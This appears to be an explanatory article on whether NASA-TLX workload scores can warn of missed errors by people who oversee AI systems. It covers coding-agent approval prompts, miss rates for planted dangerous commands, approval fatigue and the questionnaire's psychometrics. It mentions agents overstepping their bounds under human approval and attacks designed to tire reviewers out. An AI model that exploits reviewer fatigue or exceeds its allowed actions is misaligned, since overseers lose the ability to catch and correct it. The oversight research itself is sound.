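# NASA-TLX workload scores as a safety signal for people who oversee AI systems

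## What is perceived workload, and why measure it in overseers?

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a short questionnaire that measures *perceived workload*, which is how demanding a task felt to the person who did it. Sandra Hart developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental, physical and temporal demand, and their own performance, effort and frustration. NASA lists aircraft cockpits, command-and-control workstations and process control among the questionnaire's uses, and researchers now also give it to people who work with AI systems. Some of these people are *overseers*, whose safety job is to monitor what an AI system does or produces, and who can correct it, refuse it or stop it. It would be useful to know whether an overseer's workload score can warn that the overseer is about to miss errors.

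A software developer might spend an afternoon working with a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on the developer's machine. The developer must approve or reject each command in a permission prompt before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article about the company's own coding agent, reports that developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day. Users approve 97% of the commands, most of which are probably harmless. Suppose that in the fourth hour, a command comes up that would delete a live customer database. Would the developer catch it, and would a NASA-TLX score from ten minutes earlier have given anyone a reason to worry?

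Anthropic tested whether people catch such commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

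Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment, and people guarding their own code might do better. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points, and Anthropic counted prompts rather than hours. Even with these limits, a miss rate of 86% is far too high to call manual approval safe.

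Anthropic reported no workload ratings, so we don't know how the work felt to the testers. The 5% catch rate could have come from fatigue after sixty decisions in a row, which would raise a workload score, or from clicking "approve" without reading, which takes almost no effort and would lower it.

### Demand, workload and performance

*Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, a 1988 chapter by Hart and Staveland, defines workload as what it costs a person to reach a given level of performance. On this view, workload arises from the interaction between a task's requirements, the circumstances, and the skills, behavior and perceptions of the person doing it, rather than from the task alone.

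Three things that everyday speech runs together therefore need separate names:

- *Task demand* is what the job objectively requires. For the developer, that means the number of prompts, how fast they arrive and how hard the commands are to understand.
- *Perceived workload* is how demanding the job felt, as the developer reports it.
- *Performance* is how well the job went, which for an overseer includes the share of dangerous commands caught.

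Hart and Staveland's definition ties workload to a level of performance, which matters a good deal for oversight. Two developers can face the same demand, say 200 prompts, while one reads every command and the other reads none. Their workloads differ because they are performing at different levels, and the second developer could honestly report a low score.

Still, there is reason to expect felt workload to affect errors. Hart and Staveland argued that people who consider their workload excessive may behave as though they are overloaded, even when the demands are objectively low. They may drop parts of the task, respond quickly or settle for a lower standard. An overseer who did any of these would check less. This argument is part of a conceptual framework, though, and only data on real overseers would show how often this happens.

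Researchers measure workload in three main ways. They can ask people to rate it, as the NASA-TLX does. They can record bodily signals such as heart rate or pupil size, assuming that the body responds to mental effort. Or they can measure performance, either on the main task or on a small added task such as responding to a tone. Slower responses to the tone suggest that the main task leaves less spare capacity.

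Hart and Staveland thought ratings might come closest to "tapping the essence of mental workload", but they acknowledged drawbacks. People rate what they remember, and each moment of an experience displaces the one before it. Some people mean time pressure by "workload", others mean effort or stress, and you can't tell which from the number alone. There is also no "actual" workload to check a rating against. Still, people agree fairly well on which of several tasks is the most demanding, even when their numbers differ widely.

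### What an overseer does, and how an overseer fails

In 2025, computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers met for a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to work out what human oversight of AI is. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by the organizers Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, defines it as people monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system is running, to reduce risks sufficiently. The paper lists workload among the human factors that affect oversight. Its suggested measures of effectiveness include whether people detect erroneous outputs and whether they override them.

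*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) provides the philosophical groundwork. According to the summary in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), an effective overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a risk, self-control, and the motivation to do the job properly. Fatigue counts as a failure of self-control. A workload score might indicate something about self-control and perhaps about motivation. There is no obvious way to tell from the score that an overseer lacks the knowledge to recognize a bad output, and somebody who does not know what to look for may find the work quite easy.

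*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, found that people oversee AI agents by setting limits in advance, following the agent as it works, or reviewing the results afterwards. How closely they look depends on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. Lawyers and engineers distinguish a human *in the loop*, who must approve an output before it takes effect, from a human *on the loop*, who monitors the process and can step in.

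Approving an AI agent's actions is harder than it looks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an approver has to judge each step as an expert would, foresee unintended results, and keep track of the agent's plan, current state and past actions. The approver is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. The paper argues a position and reports no experiment of its own, but its list is a fair account of what careful approval would take, and it helps explain why people stop approving carefully.

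An overseer can let a bad output through, which is a *miss*, or object to a good one, which is a *false alarm*. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the detection of bad outputs as a problem in signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell bad outputs from good ones from their readiness to object.

Missed dangers and false alarms both matter. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous. A developer who approves everything is right 990 times and raises no false alarms, but has a miss rate of 100%. A developer who rejects everything misses nothing but gets no work done. Neither can tell a dangerous command from a safe one. By itself, the 97% approval rate in Claude Code is also weak evidence about misses, because even a perfect overseer would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe,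 so Anthropic needed planted commands to measure the miss rate.

Supervising an AI system also differs from using one to control something else. In an AI-mediated control interface, the person gives commands and the AI interprets, completes or carries them out, as when someone nudges a joystick toward a cup and software works out the rest of a robot arm's reach. If the software picks the wrong cup, the person sees the arm go to it. A supervisor mostly waits while the AI system chooses the actions, and a missed error may have no visible effect until much later. The developer in the example does some of both, instructing the agent and then judging its steps. Workload findings from one kind of work may therefore not apply to the other.

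### Why a cheap warning sign would help

Oversight can fail without anybody noticing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster and in greater volume than people can review, and warns that this can go on long before any specific failure is discovered. The records may look fine throughout, because every action has a human approval. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. In most cases where the agent overstepped its bounds, a human had explicitly approved the action.

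Companies that sell agents acknowledge the problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both named it as a core vulnerability in submissions to a US government consultation, while Microsoft argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. The paper also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out. Automated checks will take over some of the load, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

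The most direct way to measure an overseer's miss rate is to plant known errors and count how many get past, but this takes money and attention. Anthropic's experiment yielded one planted command per paid tester, and a company would need many more to get a reliable rate for each employee. The six NASA-TLX ratings can be collected on paper or a phone for almost no money, which is most of their appeal.

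### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

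- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

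None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The standards are still largely unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonized standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

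Article 14 of the AI Act does not mention workload or set an acceptable miss rate. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. Providers will still need some evidence that people can oversee their systems effectively. Workload scores are among the easiest kinds of evidence to collect, so it is worth settling beforehand what they are evidence of.

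### Three uses for a score

Someone might collect workload scores from overseers to compare interfaces, measure the burden on staff, or warn of missed errors. The score has to meet different requirements for each use.

*Comparing interfaces* means giving people the same task with two designs and seeing which one they find less demanding. Only the difference between the scores needs to be meaningful. In oversight, however, a design can reduce workload by making it easier to skip checks. A "don't ask again" button probably makes a developer's work more pleasant, but whether it is an improvement depends on which commands then run without the developer seeing them.

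One reason to measure perceived workload is that the burden on staff matters in its own right. Faas and colleagues warn that long periods of monitoring can make oversight monotonous, stressful and remote from the expertise people trained for. In their workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. An employer has reason to care about that even if nobody missed a wrong grade, so this reason for measuring workload holds whether or not workload is linked to errors.

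*Warning of missed errors* requires the most from the score. The score would have to change when an overseer's miss rate rises, preferably beforehand, and remain stable when the overseer is performing well. It would also have to do this for a particular person at a particular time, so an average over many people is not much help. Testing this requires a workload score and a count of missed errors from the same people in the same session, and Anthropic's experiment provided only the count.

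## How does the raw NASA-TLX turn six ratings into a score?

The raw NASA-TLX score, or raw TLX, is the plain average of six ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 100. People can give all six in under a minute. The original score was a weighted average, with each person deciding how much each rating should count. Hart (1986) offered the questionnaire to other researchers in *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)*, after a three-year program of more than 40 laboratory, simulation and in-flight experiments, and noted that it was "still undergoing evaluation". The score's meaning depends on decisions Hart's group made in the 1980s and on changes other researchers have made since, often without reporting them.

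### From 19 factors to six subscales

Hart's group first asked people in a wide range of occupations which of 19 factors meant the same thing as workload, which were related to it and which had nothing to do with it. Hart and Staveland report that few people called any given factor irrelevant. For at least 14 of the factors, more than 60% of people said the factor meant the same thing as workload. People's answers did not depend on their education or job.

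Several groups then performed laboratory tasks and simulated flights, and rated the 14 leading factors along with their overall workload. Ratings of difficulty, complexity, stress and mental effort consistently rose and fell with the overall rating, while those of time pressure, fatigue, physical effort and their own performance did so only in some conditions.

The researchers used these results to build ten scales, one for overall workload and nine for its possible components: task difficulty, time pressure, own performance, physical effort, mental effort, frustration, stress, fatigue and type of activity. Researchers used the scales in 25 studies, and Hart and Staveland analyzed 16 of them, which included 3,461 sets of ratings from 247 people. The tasks included mental arithmetic, manual tracking, flying a simulator and supervising simulated semi-automatic systems.

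Hart and Staveland wanted six subscales at most, so that people could fill them in during real operations as well as afterwards. They looked for scales that responded to changes in a task, distinguished between kinds of task, agreed with the overall rating and added information the other scales lacked. No scale did all of this well. Task difficulty correlated most strongly with overall workload (.83), but a high rating did not show what was difficult, so they split it into mental demand and physical demand. Time pressure became temporal demand. People had ranked it beforehand as the most important component of workload, but it added little to predicting their overall ratings, perhaps because few of the experiments deliberately varied it.

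Hart and Staveland merged mental and physical effort into one scale to limit the number of scales, which they admitted was "an arbitrary decision". They kept own performance because people's opinion of how they are doing affects how hard they try next, and frustration because its ratings differed between most kinds of task. They dropped stress because it overlapped heavily with frustration and could mean almost anything, and activity type and fatigue because they had little connection with overall workload.

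Dropping the fatigue scale matters for overseers. Fatigue ratings had a correlation of only .40 with overall workload, but most of the experiments varied the order of conditions so that tiredness would cancel out, which left little for a fatigue scale to measure. In the supervisory simulations, sessions often lasted as long as five hours, yet people gave lower fatigue ratings than the average for all the experiments. Hart and Staveland concluded that people regard fatigue as separate from workload. That may be right, but without the scale, a developer worn out by four hours of permission prompts has no item on which to report it, and tiredness may or may not raise the effort or frustration rating.

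### What people rate

| Subscale | What the person rates | Score of 0 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took | Low | High |
| Physical demand | How much pushing, pulling, turning or other physical activity it took | Low | High |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt from the pace of the task | Low | High |
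| Performance | How successful they think they were, and how satisfied they are with that | Good | Poor |
| Effort | How hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to perform as they did | Low | High |
| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed they felt, as opposed to content and relaxed | Low | High |

NASA's manual for the computerized version groups mental, physical and temporal demand as demands that the task imposes. Performance, effort and frustration concern the person's interaction with the task. A developer who reads every command and one who reads none might therefore give similar ratings for temporal demand but very different ones for effort. Because the raw score is the average of all six ratings, a 30-point drop in effort lowers it by only five points if the other ratings stay the same.

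People give each rating by marking a line divided into 20 equal intervals. Counting both ends, the line has 21 possible positions, which researchers score from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Hart and Staveland recommended a fairly wide range of steps, citing advice that 10 to 20 is best. With more than 20, people choose round numbers because they can't make such fine distinctions.

On the performance item, a low number means that the person thinks they did well, which is the opposite of what many people expect. Hart and Staveland justified this direction by saying that lower workload usually goes with better performance, but they warned that people could get it backwards, particularly when rating aloud. In *Tipping the Scales*, a doctoral dissertation on the questionnaire's design, Taylor (2026) found that the reversed scale does contribute to confusion and wrong answers. If a developer wants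 to report a good performance but marks 80 instead of 20, the raw score goes up by 10 points, and a researcher would have trouble spotting the mistake in the data.

Even a correctly answered performance rating records only how well people think they did. An overseer who approves a dangerous command without noticing the danger has no reason to rate their performance as poor, so the miss will not show up in the rating.

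### The two formulas

Take a developer who has spent an hour approving an agent's commands, and who gives ratings of 70 for mental demand, 5 for physical demand, 40 for temporal demand, 20 for performance, 60 for effort and 45 for frustration. The raw TLX is the sum of the ratings divided by six:

Raw TLX = (70 + 5 + 40 + 20 + 60 + 45) ÷ 6 = 240 ÷ 6 = **40**

For the weighted TLX, the developer also goes through all 15 possible pairs of subscales and picks, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. A subscale's weight is the number of times the developer picked it, from 0 to 5, and the six weights always add up to 15. Suppose the weights, in the same order as the ratings, are 5, 0, 3, 2, 4 and 1. Each rating is then multiplied by its weight, and the total is divided by 15:

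Weighted TLX = (70×5 + 5×0 + 40×3 + 20×2 + 60×4 + 45×1) ÷ 15 = 795 ÷ 15 = **53**

The developer's experience is the same in both cases, but the scores are 13 points apart. The raw TLX equals the weighted score when every weight is 2.5. The weighted score is higher than the raw score when people give their larger weights to the subscales they rated highest, as this developer did.

Real data show the same pattern. *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026) reports an average weighted score of 47.0 for F/A-18 pilots, against a raw score of 43.2. The gap was larger in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025), where seven volunteers who read a chart averaged 65 with weights and 52 without. Comparing a weighted score from one study with a raw score from another would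 therefore be a mistake.

In desk work, physical demand explains much of the gap between raw and weighted scores. It usually gets a low rating and a low weight, so it pulls down the raw score but hardly affects the weighted one. Someone who rates physical demand at zero can't get a raw score above about 83, even if every other rating is 100. This doesn't distort comparisons of the same person's raw scores over time, as long as physical demand stays near zero.

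A factor can have a large weight but a low rating, because the weights show where the workload came from and the ratings show how much of it there was. When Hart and Staveland tested the six-item version on six men, the men named physical demand as the main source of workload in one tracking task but rated it at only 26.

### Why researchers introduced weights, and why many dropped them

Hart and Staveland used weights because people mean different things by "workload", so their overall ratings of a task can differ even if it affected them in the same way. Weighting each person's ratings by that person's own priorities should bring the scores closer together. In the 16 experiments, weighted scores varied on average 20% less between people than single ratings of overall workload, and 46% less in some experiments.

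In the older nine-component version, people gave those weights in advance, thinking of workload in general, and the weights did little to make the scores more sensitive to changes in a task. For the six-item version, Hart and Staveland therefore asked people which factors had mattered in the task they had just done.

Later accounts of the procedure differ. In 2006, Hart, in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, described people giving weights at the start of a study, based on their personal definition of workload, which sounds more like the method the 1988 chapter had replaced. NASA's manual requires people to have some experience of the task before they give weights but treats the exact timing as unimportant. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021), in *Weight watchers*, find the official instructions ambiguous and would probably collect the weights before the ratings, because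 the ratings people have just given may influence their weights.

It is also unclear how much of the 20% reduction came from the weights. Averaging several ratings reduces random variation even without weights, because an unusually high answer on one item tends to offset an unusually low answer on another. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nygren argued in a 1991 critique that this explained the whole improvement. Hart and Staveland found that a simple average varied less between people than the single overall rating but more than the weighted score. This suggests the weights helped somewhat, but Hart and Staveland gave no figure for the simple average, so we can't tell how much.

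Virtanen and colleagues describe faults in the paired comparisons. A person who considers two subscales equally important cannot say so directly, because every comparison forces a choice. Anyone who answers all 15 consistently, without preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A, ends up with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, however much or little the subscales differ in importance. The lowest subscale drops out of the score, even if it mattered only slightly less than the others. No subscale can count for more than a third of the total.

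Virtanen and colleagues propose replacing the paired comparisons with methods from decision analysis. In one, called Swing, people give 100 points to the most important subscale and fewer to less important ones, with equal points for ties. Each subscale's weight is its share of all the points. Mansikka and Virtanen's 20 pilots used Swing, and at least one gave mental demand 49% of the weight, more than the paired comparisons allow.

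Many researchers have left the weights out. Miyake and Kumashiro (1993), in *Subjective mental workload assessment technique*, called the paired comparisons cumbersome and proposed simpler scoring. Hart and Staveland put the extra time at no more than two minutes for each type of task, which is not much in a laboratory but might be a lot to ask of someone mid-shift.

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo had people complete a NASA-TLX, then use a second one to rate the workload of completing the first. The median time was 156 seconds with the full paired comparisons and 81 seconds without. Median frustration was 70 with them and 40 without. The researchers still favor keeping the weights, because they show what each person found demanding, and suggest putting all 15 pairs on one page to make the comparisons less annoying. Twenty people completed the study, and three of them used the one-page version, so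 these figures are only a first indication.

Hart's 2006 survey covered 550 studies, including 29 that compared the raw and weighted forms. The raw form was more sensitive to differences between tasks in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, "so it seems you can take your pick". Hart cited one example of each result and did not say how many studies found each, so the survey doesn't show which is typical. It does suggest that leaving out the weights does no serious harm. Babaei and colleagues say the raw form is now the recommended one, although NASA's web page still defines the overall score as a weighted average. Virtanen and colleagues disagree, and consider the raw form justified only when the six subscales are known to be about equally important. Physical demand is hardly as important as the other subscales for work at a screen.

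Both formulas also assume that a ten-point step represents the same amount of workload anywhere on the line. Hart and Staveland conceded that this might not hold. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, challenge the score by asking what arithmetic such ratings can support. Babaei and colleagues cite work by Estes in which ratings followed an S-shaped curve as workload increased, so equal steps on the scale did not correspond to equal steps in workload. On that evidence, a score of 80 does not necessarily represent a third more workload than a score of 60.

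### How repeatable the scores are

Hart and Staveland asked people to rate easy and hard versions of three tasks, and repeated the study four weeks later. The two sets of ratings correlated at .83 and did not differ significantly in level. This is a good result, but the tasks (acquiring a target, grammatical reasoning and controlling an unstable display) were quite different, so people could have produced much of the correlation just by ranking them in the same order both times. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that one person's score for one job stays steady.

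If scores have a standard deviation of 17 points, as the weighted scores did in the earlier 16 experiments, a correlation of .83 implies a typical error of roughly 17 × √(1 − 0.83), or 7 points, in one person's score. The typical error in the difference between two scores is about 10 points, so a rise from 40 to 50 during a developer's shift could easily be noise. This estimate could be too pessimistic, because scores taken hours apart may be steadier than scores taken four weeks apart.

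How people give the ratings also affects the score. In the same study, ratings on a computer were on average 7 points higher than ratings on paper and 2 points higher than spoken ones. The three methods agreed closely on which tasks were more demanding, with correlations of .94 to .96, so any of them would do for comparing tasks within a study. But a company that moved its overseers from paper forms to a screen might see their scores rise by 7 points even though the job hadn't changed. Babaei and colleagues report that a later comparison by Noyes and Bruneau also found higher ratings on the computer, while Pahr and Di Bartolomeo describe the workload of its two versions as comparable.

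People also judge a task against the one they just did, and Hart warned in 2006 that a very different earlier task can shift the ratings. She also warned that people may stretch or compress the scale to fit the range of tasks in the experiment. Giving everyone the same examples of easy and hard tasks beforehand helps prevent this. People can also rate their workload after the task, while watching a replay. In two simulations described in NASA's manual, one of a helicopter and one of supervisory control, these ratings agreed closely with the ones people had given at the time. Using replays could be useful for studying overseers, because stopping them to fill in a questionnaire interrupts their work.

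The original documentation is thin by current standards. In the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* entry, expert reviewers scored the 1986 package against a 13-point checklist of good practice in developing questionnaires, and it met five. They found no reliability figure and no factor analysis, a statistical method for checking which items measure the same thing. The 1988 chapter supplied the retest correlation but no factor analysis.

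### Altered and shortened versions

Many studies that report a NASA-TLX score used something other than the original questionnaire. Babaei and colleagues examined a random sample of 75 papers from CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction. Only 14 papers specified the raw form and two the weighted form, and most of the others gave too little detail to tell which was used. Fourteen papers described a modified response scale, with 7 points in seven papers, 10 in four, 20 in two and 11 in one. In 20 papers, the researchers compared subscales without calculating an overall score. Five papers added items such as satisfaction, annoyance or fatigue.

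NASA is partly to blame for the confusion about the scales. Babaei and colleagues found two versions of the questionnaire on its website, with different labels at the ends of the scales. They also found the items described there as 7-point scales, although the official form has 21 marks.

These changes make scores hard to compare. The middle answer on a 7-point scale is 4, which corresponds to 50 on the original scale, but a researcher who divides 4 by 7 gets 57. Researchers can make a similar error with the 21 marks. The ninth mark stands for 40, because the first stands for zero, but multiplying 9 by 5 gives 45. A 7-point item also has steps of about 17 points, compared with 5 on the original, so a small change in how a task felt may not change the rating. Taylor found that the response format and the rounding of answers both significantly affected the distribution of ratings, and that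 the format could affect which differences were statistically significant.

Dropping an item also changes the score. Without physical demand, the developer's raw score in the example would be 47 instead of 40. In the 2006 survey, Hart counted 12 articles in which researchers had deleted subscales and six in which they had added some. Hart did not object to adapting the questionnaire to a particular job, but wanted researchers to test the new version before relying on it. Calling every variant "NASA-TLX" makes it hard to tell when the original is useful.

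Mansikka and Virtanen tested shorter forms of the raw NASA-TLX with fighter pilots. The pilots completed all six ratings after 716 simulator missions, and the researchers then recalculated the scores from fewer items. Physical demand averaged only 14 out of 100. The average of the other five items ranked the missions in almost the same order as the full raw score, with a rank correlation of .98. For the average of just mental demand, temporal demand and frustration, the correlation was .83.

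Some of that agreement was inevitable, because the short scores reuse ratings from the full one. Mansikka and Virtanen recommend checking the short forms against independent measures, such as performance or brain activity. Based on the average ratings they report, the short forms would also give higher means, about 49 with five items and 52 with three, compared with 43 with all six.

Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, changed the questionnaire's items instead, replacing frustration with emotional demand, and performance with the demand of monitoring one's own performance. The new items fitted together better as a measure of workload. The researchers suggested that physical demand might also be removed, which would leave five items.

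Dropping the physical demand rating would probably lose little information about overseers. The three-item form is riskier because it also leaves out effort, the rating most likely to fall when a developer starts approving commands without reading them.

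## Does the score measure workload and pick up real differences in difficulty?

NASA-TLX scores usually rise when researchers make a task much harder, especially if the same people rate both versions. It is less clear that the scores measure workload, because they agree only loosely with other measures of it.

*Scale sensitivity* means that scores change when task demand changes. A researcher could test it by doubling the number of permission prompts a developer faces and checking whether the developer's score goes up. *Convergent validity* means that the score agrees with other measures of workload, such as a second questionnaire or heart rate. A questionnaire can be sensitive without having convergent validity, because the developer can see that the prompts have doubled and might give a higher rating for that reason alone.

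### Easy and hard versions of a task

To validate the six-item version, Hart and Staveland had six men perform 13 laboratory tasks, each in at least eight blocks. The tasks included mental rotation, logical reasoning, tracking a target and several combinations of two tasks at once. One was a supervisory control task called POPCORN, in which the researchers varied how fast items moved on the screen and how often new groups arrived. Average workload rose from 47 in the easiest version to 73 in the hardest, while the men's task scores fell from 700 to 200. Once performance stopped improving with practice, the workload scores stopped changing too, which suggests that the men were rating consistently.

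The repetition made each man's ratings more precise, but six men can't show how other people would respond. Hart and Staveland also found that the six ratings accounted for 78% to 90% of the variation in a single rating of overall workload. Both sets of ratings were the same men's opinions, which makes this result less impressive.

Later researchers have tested many more people. Pontiggia, Gomez-Merino and colleagues (2024), in *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, reviewed 19 articles on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer test based on the work of a flight crew. People taking it respond to warning lights, keep a target centered with a joystick, answer radio messages addressed to them and balance the fuel in two tanks, often all at once. The mean NASA-TLX score was 25.3 for the easy versions and 62.8 for the hard ones.

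These averages come from fewer than 19 studies, because several research teams used a different workload scale or none. The easy and hard versions also differed greatly in demand, with medians of 3 and 23.5 events a minute, so the averages don't show whether the questionnaire would detect a 20% increase. Scores ranged from 10 to 56 for easy versions and from 45 to 77 for hard ones, so a score of 50 could have come from either.

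Pontiggia and colleagues also checked whether studies with more events per minute had higher scores. The event rate accounted for 74% of the variation in scores among the hard versions of the tasks, but only 23% among the easy versions. The questionnaire may therefore follow demand less closely when there is little to do, as is the case for many overseers. In one of the reviewed experiments, people performed worse just after a switch from hard to easy than when the task had been easy throughout, but their NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly.

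Smaller increases in demand can still show up in the scores. Hardy (2021, *Neuroergonomics*) describes an experiment in which 174 students solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs. Raw scores went up with each added disk. At each number of disks, the students who needed more moves and more time also reported more workload.

Hardy also cites a study by Devos and colleagues, who gave healthy older adults a memory test that involved comparing each item with an earlier one in the series. Average scores rose from 19.5 in the easiest version to 28.2 when people had to remember one step back, and to 50.9 at two steps back. The standard deviations were between 16 and 19 points, so the nine-point rise between the first two versions was much smaller than the ordinary differences between people. The questionnaire could detect that rise in a group, but nobody could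 tell from a single score of 28 which version a person had done.

### Patient monitoring

Reading patient monitors is the closest of these tasks to overseeing an AI system, because a clinician has to notice that something is wrong and work out what it is. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* (Said, Gozdzik and colleagues, 2020) pooled four computer-based experiments with about 130 anesthesia and intensive care staff in Zurich, Winterthur and Frankfurt. The clinicians completed 1,160 raw TLX questionnaires without the physical demand item.

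In one experiment, clinicians saw a patient's vital signs for 3 or 10 seconds and then recalled the patient's condition. In another, they saw six patients at once, two of them in critical condition, for 10 or 30 seconds. A third experiment added mental arithmetic as a distraction. In the fourth, clinicians diagnosed clotting problems from blood test results. Each experiment compared a conventional display with a new one that turned the readings into an animated patient or blood clot. For example, the animated patient gives off heat when the real patient's temperature is too high.

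Said and colleagues had no independent measure of workload to check the scores against. They worked out instead how the scores ought to behave if they measured workload, and most of these expectations held:

- Distraction raised the total score and every one of the five ratings.
- Staff physicians scored 8 points lower than residents, who had less experience. Nurse anesthetists scored about the same as residents, although many had more experience.
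- Scores were 6 points lower in the second half of the tasks than in the first.
- Men and women gave similar scores, as the researchers had expected.
- Clinicians gave lower scores when they answered correctly and when they felt confident in their answer.
- The new displays lowered the score by 14 points, from an average of 54.6 to 40.2.

The link between correct answers and lower workload scores matters most for oversight, because misreading a monitor is a lot like missing an error, but it is also the hardest result to interpret. The researchers tested each factor separately, and earlier analyses had found that the new displays helped clinicians make correct diagnoses, so some of the link may just reflect which display a clinician was using. Difficult cases would also produce both more mistakes and higher ratings. Clinicians' opinions of their own performance could explain part of the link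 too, since they make up a fifth of the five-item score, although correct answers also went with lower ratings on the other four items.

Workload scores might work as a warning sign whatever the reason they go together with mistakes, as long as they keep doing so. But these clinicians knew they had a question to answer, and after seeing a monitor for three seconds, they could often tell they were guessing. A developer who misses a danger altogether doesn't know there is a question to answer. Confident clinicians also reported less workload, so an overseer who is confidently wrong might well report little.

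The study was also limited by its tasks, which were short tests rather than shifts. The researchers took no physiological measures, which they acknowledged a true validation would need. They had also invented and patented the new displays, and were developing one of them into a product with Philips. Clinicians could see which display was new, so some of the 14-point drop may reflect what they expected it to do. The results for distraction and experience don't have this problem and are good evidence that the raw TLX is sensitive.

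### A harder task with no higher score

The most direct evidence against the questionnaire comes from an experiment by Babaei and colleagues, who tested it on typing, a standard task in human-computer interaction research. They analyzed data from 98 people who typed sentences online using only the space bar. Groups of letters lit up in turn, and people pressed the bar when the group with the letter they wanted was lit. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard version.

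People in the hard version needed 11.8 steps of the highlight to enter each character, compared with 5.6 in the easy version, presumably because they often missed their letter and had to wait for it to come round again. But the average raw TLX was 48 for the hard version and 52 for the easy one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Everyone also completed the Multiple Resources Questionnaire (MRQ), on which people rate how heavily a task uses 17 mental and physical processes, such as short-term memory and judging distances between objects. It did not distinguish the two versions either. Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at only .23. Raw TLX scores correlated at −.23 with typing speed, so people who reported more workload tended to type slightly slower. This correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation in typing speed, and Babaei and colleagues concluded that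 it was too weak to predict anyone's performance.

Sampling error doesn't adequately explain the questionnaire's failure to show higher workload on the hard version. If each group had about 49 people, the reported standard deviations of 14 and 21 imply that the difference of −4 is uncertain by about 7 points either way. The hard version might have raised the true average by 3 points, but it is unlikely to have raised it by 10.

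A better objection is that the hard version may not have felt much harder. Entering a character took about twice as many steps, but each step took half as long. The average time per character was therefore 5.6 seconds in the easy version (5.64 steps × 1.0 seconds) and 5.9 seconds in the hard one (11.81 steps × 0.5 seconds), a difference of only about 5%. People in the hard version missed more chances to press the bar but had a shorter wait for the next one, and waiting for a slow highlight may itself be frustrating. Babaei and colleagues consider this kind of explanation unlikely because earlier research had found that faster highlighting led to more errors. But more errors don't necessarily make a task feel harder if they add very little time.

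Dropout might also have hidden a difference. Of the 188 people who started the experiment, 88 did not finish. If more of them gave up on the hard version, the people left in that group would have been the ones who coped well with it.

The low correlation with the MRQ is weak evidence against the NASA-TLX in particular. Several MRQ items concern faces, voices or touch, which have little to do with pressing a space bar, and the MRQ failed the same sensitivity test. Other workload questionnaires correlate more strongly with one another in some studies, but not all.

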